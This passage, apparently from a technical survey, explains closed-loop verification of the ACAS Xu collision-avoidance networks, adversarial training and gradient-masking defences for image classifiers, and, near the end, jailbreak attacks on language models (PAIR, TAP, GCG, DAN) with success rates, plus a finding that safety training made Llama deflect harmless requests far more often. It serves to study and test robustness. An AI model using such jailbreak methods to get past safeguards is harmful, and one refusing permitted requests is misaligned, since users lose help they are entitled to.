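They began with all possible collisions instead of trying out starting positions. They sorted the collisions into cells by the aircraft's relative position, their speeds, the drone's heading, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft had been level throughout or had been closing vertically. Cells 500 feet wide, with speed steps of 100 feet per second and heading steps of 1.5 degrees, gave a total of 1,267,200 cells.

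For each cell, Bak and Tran computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This calculation is exact because the drone turns at a known rate and the intruder flies straight. An earlier state is possible only if the networks give the advisory that the calculation assumed, such as "weak right" for a weak right turn. Bak and Tran therefore ran the networks on the earlier states, discarded those that produced a different advisory, and went back another second from the rest. If no states remain, no path leads to that collision. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

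A cell contains infinitely many exact positions, so the networks cannot be run on all of them. Bak and Tran rounded each state to a grid before giving it to a network, so one run gave the advisory for a whole grid cell. This works for a network of any size or design, but it changes the system slightly. Whenever the search found a path to a collision, they replayed the encounter from its starting point on the original networks, without rounding. If the replay did not end in a collision, they made the grid finer and searched again. They proved that this process must end, either with a collision in the original system or with a proof that the rounded system is safe, which does not prove that the original is safe.

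The first collisions usually appeared in less than a minute, and they also happened in the replay. In one, the intruder came up from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the drone flew at 114. Based on their starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed about 4,260 feet apart if the drone had flown straight. But when the intruder was 54,500 feet away, the system advised a weak right turn, and it kept advising right turns for most of the next minute. This brought the drone back into the intruder's path, and the two aircraft came within 254 feet.

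Another collision involved a much slower intruder, at 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the end, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right as the intruder passed directly behind the drone and the input for its direction jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. The two directions are physically the same, but they lie at opposite ends of the input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. A local robustness check with a small radius would have missed the jump, because the two inputs are too far apart to count as neighbours.

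### Where the proof holds and where it stops

Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried restricting the drone to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe in this range after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof checks the aircraft's positions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross a zone 1,000 feet wide in half a second, so the proof does not strictly rule out a collision between checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to cover these gaps.

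The guarantee did not extend far below 1,000 feet per second. Between 950 and 1,000, the search found a collision in the original system with the drone flying at 964.1 feet per second and the intruder at about 1,198. The aircraft began at different altitudes and lost their vertical separation after 75 seconds, when they were 498.5 feet apart horizontally, 1.5 feet inside the limit. This failure is much milder than the turn back into the intruder's path, but it refutes any claim that the system is safe at all speeds above 950.

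### What random simulation missed

Bak and Tran also tested how well random simulation would find collisions under the same ideal assumptions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for level flight and another 100 for aircraft closing vertically, with random starting positions and speeds. In level flight, there were 17.07 collisions per batch on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters, which would have been enough to show that the system was not always safe. When the aircraft were closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so more than nine batches in ten had no collisions.

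By the 3/n bound, a clean batch supports the claim that fewer than one encounter in 500,000 ends in a collision. The actual rate was about one in 21 million, so the claim would have been true, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from the clean batch that no collisions existed.

The simulated collisions also gave a misleading picture of where the danger lay:

| Speed in collisions found, feet per second | 150 million random runs | Backward search |
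|---|---|---|
| Fastest drone, level flight | 452.3 | 881.6 |
| Fastest drone, closing vertically | 343.0 | 964.1 |
| Slowest intruder, level flight | 927.6 | 390.1 |

An engineer with only the simulations might have concluded that a minimum speed of 500 feet per second would make the drone safe. Backward search is better at finding such cases because the computation it needs does not depend on how often they occur in random encounters. It is practical here because the networks have only five inputs and the equations of motion are simple.

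### An early prototype and a different measure

These results do not show that the ACAS Xu in today's standard is unsafe. Bak and Tran studied an early prototype, and the standardised system does not use these networks. It uses lookup tables, which take up 5 gigabytes according to *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024). Bak and Tran also did not run the same search on the original table, so the collisions may come from the compression or from the rules that the networks learned to copy.

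The developers had also never promised zero collisions. *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Riedel, 2025) explains that regulators judge these systems by a risk ratio. Engineers simulate each encounter with and without the system, then divide the risk of a near miss with it by the risk without it. If 1,000 encounters would end in near misses without the system, and the system prevents 900 of them but causes 20 new ones, the ratio is 120/1,000, or 0.12, and flying with the system is much safer.

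This standard seems reasonable, since no system can protect a slow drone from a faster aircraft that is trying to hit it. The encounters in such tests also resemble real traffic, in which a drone flying at 114 feet per second will rarely meet an aircraft flying at close to the speed of sound. But a good risk ratio describes average performance, so it is compatible with the 20 new near misses. An operator who wants to know whether the system ever makes a safe encounter dangerous needs different evidence.

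### Closed-loop proofs before and since

Before Bak and Tran, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that two simplified, open-source systems, one modelled on early ACAS Xu, were safe over whole sequences of advisories. According to Bak and Tran, that proof fixed the drone's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, and took 227 hours of processor time. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded version of the larger prototype safe in about a minute. So the networks that caused collisions elsewhere in their operating range were safe, at least after rounding, at the one pair of speeds the earlier proof covered. A closed-loop proof can therefore be local too, if it fixes a condition that varies in use.

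Much of the field still tests its tools on single runs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) again used the original ten ACAS Xu properties, as 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. Some of the original checks had run for days. The benchmark compares the speed of verifiers fairly, but solving all 186 problems would not rule out any of Bak and Tran's collisions.

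Closed-loop proofs remain much harder. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call scalability "the central obstacle" and say that current tools cannot handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of real autonomous systems. One family of tools computes the range of possible states after each step and feeds it into the next, so overestimates build up, as they do across the layers of an image classifier. Another encodes the network and the motion precisely enough to avoid much of this buildup, but becomes too slow for large networks.

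The paper's own method links a copy of the controller and the equations of motion for every time step into one chain of calculations. It computes bounds through the whole chain and splits the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. This preserves the connection between each state and the states that follow, which the step-by-step approach tends to lose. The paper reports significant improvements over earlier tools. The guarantee covers a fixed number of steps from a stated set of starting states.

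Other engineers are trying to make the controller easier to trust. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid that pairs a small network with a lookup table to keep the table's provable correctness. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) replaces the networks with graphs that let repeated parts of a table share storage. Either approach could remove errors from compressing the table, but neither would help if following the table's own advice for a minute led a drone into trouble.

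Stroeve and colleagues found a problem of this kind when they simulated 72 encounters between two drones that both carried the standardised, table-based ACAS Xu. In one encounter, the remote pilots followed the system's early guidance and responded to most updates after 4.5 seconds. The drones kept swerving and still had not passed each other when the simulation ended, five minutes after they would originally have met. They stayed at a safe distance, but no operator would accept such a flight. When the pilots took 14.5 seconds to respond instead, the drones passed each other.

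Sensor errors broke the deadlock in seven of ten runs. They also made the drones less likely to lose their required separation under most of the settings tested, perhaps because small random differences stop two identical systems from mirroring each other. A closed-loop system can therefore do better with sensor errors than with the perfect sensors that Bak and Tran assumed to give the prototype its best chance.

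## Adversarial training and the worst case it can find

Bak and Tran could search backwards from every possible collision because the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs. A colour photograph has thousands, so researchers who want a robust image classifier usually settle for a less thorough search. In adversarial training, they follow gradients to find errors, then train the network on them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, called this the most effective defence against adversarial examples. How far the trained network can be trusted depends on whether the search finds the worst errors.

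### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as one formula. θ stands for the network's parameters, L for the loss, and δ for a change to an image x with label y:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The allowed changes are usually those inside a norm ball of radius ε. An attacker who knows the parameters picks the worst change for each image, which gives the maximum. The trainer then looks for parameters that make this maximum small on average. If the trainer could bring the whole expression close to zero, almost no image would have an allowed change that fools the network, whatever method the attacker used.

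Training alternates between two steps on each small batch of images:

1. With the parameters fixed, PGD alters every image to raise the loss. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a ball of radius 8/255.
2. With the altered images fixed, the trainer adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss on them.

The second step ignores how the attacker will respond to the new parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that a small adjustment that lowers the loss at the worst input also lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem's conditions fail here, since the loss has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

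Adversarially trained networks resisted attacks much better than ordinary ones. With ε = 0.3, a single-step attack cut an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. After adversarial training, a network of the same design kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack in the paper. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under attack, a result Mądry and colleagues called "far from satisfactory".

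### From many restarts to all gradient-based attacks

The case for trusting PGD rests on the 100,000 restarts per image, which found many separate maxima with similar losses. These maxima lay about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss dipped along the line between any two of them. From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network that resists PGD should resist every attack that relies only on gradients. They compared this to cryptography, where security also depends on limits to an attacker's computation.

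By the 3/n rule, 100,000 restarts without an outlier are fairly strong evidence that, for the images tested, fewer than 0.003% of starting points lead PGD to a much higher loss. Small differences between peaks still matter. The MNIST network's accuracy was 93.2% against one run of 40 steps and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps each.

The inference assumes that much higher maxima either do not exist or are so hard to reach that no gradient-based attack will find them. If one exists and PGD never reaches it, training does nothing to remove it. The loss that PGD finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum, whereas a certificate requires an upper bound. Training can reduce the lower bound either by making the network more robust or by making PGD worse at finding errors. The restart experiments suggest that PGD still worked well on a few networks, but they do not guarantee that it will work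 on every network that training might produce.

### When the training attack stops working

Adversarial training can go wrong when it uses a weaker attack. PGD training is slow because each attack step needs another gradient. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) tried replacing PGD with the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, which moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. With a random starting point and several engineering shortcuts, they trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes. PGD training took 17 minutes with the same shortcuts and about 80 hours without them.

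Small changes to the recipe made the difference between success and total failure. These are their results for ε = 8/255:

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

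Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked it through one training run. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under the single-step attack used in training jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who monitored only the training attack would have thought robustness had doubled.

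A single-step attack finds the worst change only if the loss is close to linear inside the ball. Suppose one pixel can move by up to 1, and the loss after a move of δ is 1 + 4δ − 5δ². The slope at the start is +4, so the single-step attack moves the pixel by 1 and ends at a loss of 0, below the starting loss of 1. An attack with small steps would stop near δ = 0.4, where the loss is 1.8.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how linear the loss was by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. A score of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. During the collapse, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the image no longer gave useful information about the rest of the ball. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes this as gradient masking, in which the network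 learns to make its gradients useless to an attacker without removing its errors.

Even a network with a single layer of four filters can collapse this way. In one such network, one filter had become an edge detector that amplified noise. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set that filter to zero, the score rose from 0.08 to 0.71.

They also found that the random start was a weaker remedy than it had seemed. A single step of 7/255 with no randomness worked equally well, which suggests that the random start helps mainly by making the average change smaller, rather than by exposing the network to more varied changes, as Wong and colleagues thought. The random start prevented the collapse up to a radius of 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero again.

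A penalty on misaligned gradients prevented the collapse at every radius tested, up to 32/255, though it made single-step training about three times slower. Catastrophic overfitting is also easy to detect when a stronger attack is available, and Wong and colleagues suggest running PGD on a few images during training and stopping when accuracy drops. Developers who train with PGD itself have no stronger attack that takes similarly little compute to check it with. Training with more than one step can also collapse, as two-step PGD training did at larger radii.

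### An exact attack and weights that never settle

Adversarial training can fail even if the attack always finds the true maximum. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies a case simple enough to solve exactly. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds the results, and predicts the positive class if the total is positive and the negative class otherwise. In each round, the attacker changes the data in the worst possible way for the current weights, and the trainer then finds the best weights for the changed data.

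A feature might average 0.1 in the positive class and −0.1 in the negative class, with an attacker who can shift any feature by up to 0.3. If the classifier gives this feature a positive weight, the worst attack lowers it by 0.3 in the positive class and raises it by 0.3 in the negative class. The averages become −0.2 and 0.2. A high value now indicates the negative class, so the trainer gives the feature a negative weight. In the next round, the attacker starts from the original data and shifts it the other way, making the averages 0.4 and −0.4. The trainer switches back to a positive weight, and the cycle repeats.

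Balcan and colleagues prove that a weight of this kind cannot keep its sign from one round to the next if the feature's average is smaller than the attacker's budget. With enough weak features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, training never converges. Each new classifier is the best response to the previous attack, but the attacker then switches to a different one.

The game still has an equilibrium, and its classifier is unique and robust. In the example, the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.1, which makes the feature's average zero in both classes. The feature then carries no useful information, so the trainer gives it a weight of zero, and the attacker gains nothing from a different shift. The attack that leads to this robust classifier uses only a third of the budget, while the worst attack on each classifier keeps the cycle going.

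Balcan and colleagues ran an experiment with one feature that matched the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak features that the attacker could reverse. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. They then put the formula for the worst attack into the training objective, so that training accounted for the attacker's response. This classifier was 70% accurate with or without an attack.

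The proof assumes that the trainer finds the best weights in every round, whereas Mądry and colleagues adjusted the weights only slightly before running a new attack. Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish zeros from ones in MNIST and found the two methods about equally robust with one gradient step per round. With two steps, alternating training's robust accuracy dropped by 10 points, and with three by almost 20. The cycle is therefore a weak objection to adversarial training as people usually practise it, but a good reason not to train too long against one fixed set of attacks.

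An equilibrium may also involve randomness. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an attacker can make either of two classifiers wrong every time, but a classifier picked between them by coin flip is wrong only 75% of the time. A single fixed network cannot reproduce that random choice.

### Other images and other kinds of change

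The formula averages over all images, but the developer has only the training set. Wang and colleagues studied the standard practice of making parameter updates smaller late in training. Robust accuracy kept rising on the training images but fell sharply on test images. The fall did not occur when the updates stayed the same size. They argue that smaller updates let the network memorise the attacks on its training images, and that this creates new weaknesses around other images. A developer therefore has to measure robustness on images not used in training.

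Even on those images, the result applies only to the kind of change used in training. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network against changes of up to 4/255 per colour value, and its accuracy under that attack was 71.0%. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between that attack and one that limits the sum of all the changes to about 7.8, enough to switch seven colour values fully on or off. When the alternative was instead a small rotation and shift, accuracy was 8.7%.

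Part of the problem may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh analyse data much like Balcan and colleagues', with one strong feature and many weak ones. An attacker who can make a small change to every feature can reverse all the weak ones, so the classifier should rely on the strong one. But an attacker who can put the whole change into one feature can reverse the strong one. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier has an average error of at least 50% across the two attacks, which a classifier could match by always giving the same answer. The robust equilibrium in the previous example would fail against the second attacker, because it relies almost entirely on one feature.

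The trade-off is less extreme on real images. For each image, a CIFAR-10 network was trained on whichever of the two pixel attacks was more damaging. Its accuracy was 61.1% when the attacker could use either attack, compared with a best possible 66.2% if there were no trade-off. But training on a list of attacks does not cover their combinations. A network trained on both pixel changes and rotations had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to pick one, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with a smaller pixel change.

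PGD can also make a network look robust to types of change it wasn't trained on. Mądry and colleagues used it to test their MNIST network against Euclidean changes and reported good accuracy up to a radius of 4.5. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network of the same design in the same way and also tested it with attacks that need no gradients. Its accuracy at a radius of 2 was 11.3%. The original conjecture covered only attacks that use gradients, so this result does not refute it, but anyone who relied on the PGD test would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

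The results on larger photographs are also mixed. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested 32 attacks of five types on networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Training against strong elastic distortions, which bend an image as if it were printed on rubber, improved accuracy under those distortions but reduced it under every other type. Compared with training against per-pixel changes, training against Euclidean changes gave slightly less protection from per-pixel changes and more from every other type. Some robustness carries over, but developers have to measure it for each type. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) added four new attacks and found that existing defences gave little protection against attacks absent from training.

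### How well the method has held up

PGD training has a much better record than its rivals against the kind of attack it was designed for. Wong and colleagues noted in 2020 that stronger attacks had defeated many other defences, while PGD training had survived. Mądry and colleagues had invited anyone to attack their networks, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that nobody broke them. They also cite Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein's 2020 re-evaluation of most recent defences, in which only methods that used extra unlabelled data beat standard PGD training. The robustness of other defences presented as better had been overstated.

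Wong and colleagues trained an MNIST network small enough for exact verification, which allows a direct check on how much PGD misses. At a radius of 0.1, the network's accuracy was 97.66% under PGD and 96.7% under exact verification, so PGD missed an error on about one image in a hundred. This is probably the best evidence for the method, because it compares the search with the true worst case. But the network was trained for a radius of 0.3, where the exact calculation was too large to finish. Larger networks have the same problem, so their developers still have to rely on attacks.

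### Current work on images and language models

Catastrophic overfitting remains a problem for low-compute adversarial training on images. *SORA* (2026), which studies second-order attacks for fast adversarial training, still includes the single-step method as a baseline to show whether other methods avoid catastrophic overfitting.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) turns adversarial training into a game between language models. An attacker model rewrites a request while keeping its meaning, and a defender model answers. The defender should offer a safe alternative to a harmful request and real help with a harmless one. Another language model compares pairs of results and picks the better one for each player, and both players learn from these choices at the same time.

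The attacker earns a reward when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The two players' goals are not exact opposites, because an attacker rewarded for any bad response could win by making the defender produce gibberish. A penalty also keeps the attacker's text close to that of an ordinary language model, so the search mostly covers readable language.

Paulus and colleagues tested the defenders with outside attacks that adapted to each model. PAIR and TAP produce readable prompts, while GCG uses the model's gradients to build text that is usually unreadable. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded:

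| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after | Llama3.1-8B, before | Llama3.1-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 24.4% |

The training transferred to attacks not used in it. It transferred less well to unreadable text, which Paulus and colleagues deliberately left out and suggest catching with a separate filter. An earlier method, in which one model is both attacker and defender, did slightly better against GCG on Qwen (a 23.4% attack success rate) but far worse against PAIR (37.2%). Some readable attacks also still succeeded often after Paulus and colleagues' training. On DAN, a benchmark of jailbreak prompts, the success rate against Llama fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%.

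Training the attacker along with the defender helped more on some tests than on others. When Paulus and colleagues taught Qwen's attacker only the required format, attacks from one set of adversarial prompts succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% when they also trained the attacker to succeed. On another set, the rates were 5.1% and 4.7%. The safer models were also less helpful, and the drop was much larger for Llama. On harmless prompts from one of the benchmarks, the rate of helpful answers fell from 100% to 94.4% for Qwen and from 98.8% to 69.9% for Llama.

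## Defences that only blocked gradient-based attacks

Catastrophic overfitting accidentally masks a network's gradients during training, so attackers can no longer follow them to the remaining errors. Many researchers have built defences with the same effect, usually unintentionally. These defences did well in tests because the standard attacks follow gradients, and only other kinds of attack revealed the errors.

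Because attacks can miss errors, they give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If they change the answer on 40 of 100 images, robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack might lower that bound to zero. A certificate gives a lower bound. For one MNIST network, the developers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a radius of 0.3 and reported 96.38% under attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lowered the second figure to 93.96%, so the true value lies between 93.32% and 93.96%. Most networks have no useful certificate, so nobody knows how far their true robust accuracy lies below the measured value.

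### How gradients become useless

To see how gradient masking works, suppose an image has a single pixel with value 0.45, the loss equals the pixel's value, and the network makes an error whenever the loss exceeds 0.5. The attacker may change the pixel by up to 0.1. The loss has a slope of 1, so PGD raises the pixel to 0.55 and finds the error.

Now suppose the developer rounds the loss down to a multiple of 0.001. The loss barely changes, but its graph becomes a staircase, with a slope that is zero on every step and undefined at the edges. PGD moves the pixel in the direction given by the sign of the slope, so when the slope is zero, the pixel stays where it started. A value of 0.55 still causes an error. To find it, the attacker only has to compare the loss at 0.44 and 0.46, which gives a slope of 0.02/0.02 = 1. A random start would also hit the error a quarter of the time in this example,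 but random changes rarely fool a network whose input has hundreds of pixels.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example and reports a real defence that came close to it. The defence's last stage took the exponential of each value and then the logarithm of the result. Mathematically, this leaves the values unchanged, but on a computer it makes the gradients unstable. Removing that stage broke the defence.

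Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can mask gradients:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step function or an unstable calculation.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation. The slopes of the stages multiply, so fifty stages that each halve the slope shrink it by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

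Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Each defence's paper argued that it would resist an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. One of the seven was a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its developers had not intended it as a defence.

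Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that a brightness of 0.66 on ten levels becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 0.031 per colour value, or about 8/255. To attack it, Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding's steps when they computed the network's output but replaced them with smooth ramps when they computed the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, well below the 47% they measured with adversarial training alone. The network had been trained against a weaker attack, so it had not learned to handle the errors that a stronger one finds. In the original results, adversarial images made for a different network had already reduced accuracy to 67%. An attack made without access to the target network should do worse than one with full access, so this suggested that the 80% figure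 was too high.

Another defence randomly resized each ImageNet photograph and added a border before classifying it. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, which used a small, fixed set of resizings, and they considered an attack on the full range computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over fresh random resizings at every step, and accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten random runs. PixelDefend, which cleans each image with a generative model before classifying it, causes vanishing gradients. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 46% to 9%.

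### Attacks designed for one defence

Athalye and colleagues urged researchers to test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. According to Tramèr and colleagues, researchers tested almost no defences this way in 2017 but nearly all of them by 2020. Tramèr's team then chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke them all with already well-known techniques. The developers had often reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without changing it to fit their own.

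One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the loss jumps up and down even when the image changes by less than 0.1%. The gradient describes only the small flat patch around the current point. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random changes at each of 100 steps. Their attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%. The defence had removed most of the protection that adversarial training gives by itself.

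A second defence tried to detect attacks by adding noise to an image and rejecting the image if the class scores shifted too much. Its developers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Images made by PGD stand out because the network tends to be unusually confident about them. Images from some other attacks stand out because they lie just past the boundary between two classes, where a little noise changes the answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for a small change that would give the attacked image the same scores as an ordinary image from another class. After they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of their images.

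No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### A standard set of attacks

A month later, Croce and Hein automated part of the work with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and one uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

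Two of the attacks differ mainly in the loss they try to raise, which matters because of rounding. If a network has two classes and scores the correct one 2 points higher, it gives the wrong class a probability of about 12%. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change any of the network's answers, but it raises the lead to 200 points and lowers the wrong class's probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The gradient of the usual loss shrinks with that probability, so single-precision arithmetic rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein added a loss that divides one difference between scores by another, so the scale cancels out.

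AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy below the reported figure for all but one of 49 networks from recent papers on defences. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks, including eight where it was more than 30, and one network fell from 64.25% to zero. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which the network's developers had obtained using an attack that required much more computation.

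AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. It reduced the robust accuracy of a network with k-Winners-Take-All from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%, but an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for that defence reduced it to 0.16%. Croce and Hein therefore present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and say developers should add their own attacks.

### A checklist that a masked defence can pass

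Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the network does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradients miss.
- A larger radius does not help the attacker.

They warned that the list might not cover every case, but many researchers came to treat a defence with none of the signs as free of masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. Parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside the network and learns during training how strong the noise should be, passes all five checks. On 100 classes of ImageNet at a radius of 4/255, an adversarially trained network had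 50.94% accuracy under PGD without the noise and 60.60% with it. When Popovic and colleagues averaged each gradient over 25 samples of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, so the noise had in fact reduced robustness by more than 6 points.

The checks probably missed this because the noise weakened PGD without stopping it. PGD still did better than a single-step attack, as it should, so the comparison showed nothing unusual. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist but concede that this may still miss some cases.

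Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, treats masking as a matter of degree and compares several attacks on the same CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives accuracy at a radius of 8/255:

| Defence | No attack | Single step | PGD | Attack without gradients | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training at 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| Single-step training at 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
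| Feature Scatter | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |

The flaw is easy to detect in the network with single-step training, because that network was more accurate under the single-step attack than under no attack. It is much harder to detect in Feature Scatter, a published defence. PGD was stronger than the single-step attack, the attack without gradients was only half a point stronger than PGD, and PGD with no size limit reduced accuracy to zero. Someone who ran only those tests would have overestimated Feature Scatter's robustness by at least 28 points.

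### Testing the attack on problems with known answers

To check whether an attack is too weak, one can run it on a network that is certain to have adversarial examples. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build such a network from the defence itself. For each test image, they sample random points well inside the norm ball and on its surface. They then replace only the network's last layer with one that puts the inner points in one class and the surface points in another. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every sampled surface point is an adversarial example for the original image. They then run the developers' own attack on the modified network. If it finds no adversarial examples, it is too weak to support a claim about the original defence.

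Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to thirteen published defences, some of which Tramèr and colleagues had already broken. In eleven cases, the original attack failed the test because it found a known error less than 95% of the time. For one defence that nobody had yet broken, the attack succeeded on only 4% of the images because a bug let part of the network keep adjusting itself during the attack. With the bug fixed and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the attack passed the test perfectly, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

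Two flawed evaluations still passed the test. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the class the network predicted rather than away from the correct class, so it sometimes corrected mistakes the network had already made. The test could not detect this flaw because the modified network classifies every starting image correctly. Passing is therefore only weak evidence that an evaluation is sound. If an evaluation fails, the reported robustness has little support, though the defence is not necessarily broken.

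*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to language models. Text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker cannot change it by a tiny amount, as they can with a pixel, and gradients are a much rougher guide to which changes will work. Two existing optimizers, ARCA and GBDA, rarely got toxic text from a chat model trained not to produce it. This could have meant that the training worked or that the optimizers were weak.

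To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases from harmless text:

1. They took a short passage from Wikipedia and put many different token sequences in front of it, trying every possible sequence or, if there were too many, a million random ones.
2. They recorded which token GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, produced after each combination.
3. They chose a very rare output, with a frequency of about one in a million, as the target. The search had already produced it, so at least one solution had to exist.
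4. They gave each optimizer the passage and the target and measured how often it found a sequence that worked.

Brute force solves every test case by construction, while ARCA solved 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%. When Carlini and colleagues let the two optimizers use ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, the rates rose to only 30.6% and 9.5%. If an optimizer misses most of the solutions known to exist, its failure to find an attack is very weak evidence that a model is robust. The test used only GPT-2, because brute force takes a lot of computation, but Carlini and colleagues expected the optimizers to do even worse on aligned models, which are harder to attack.

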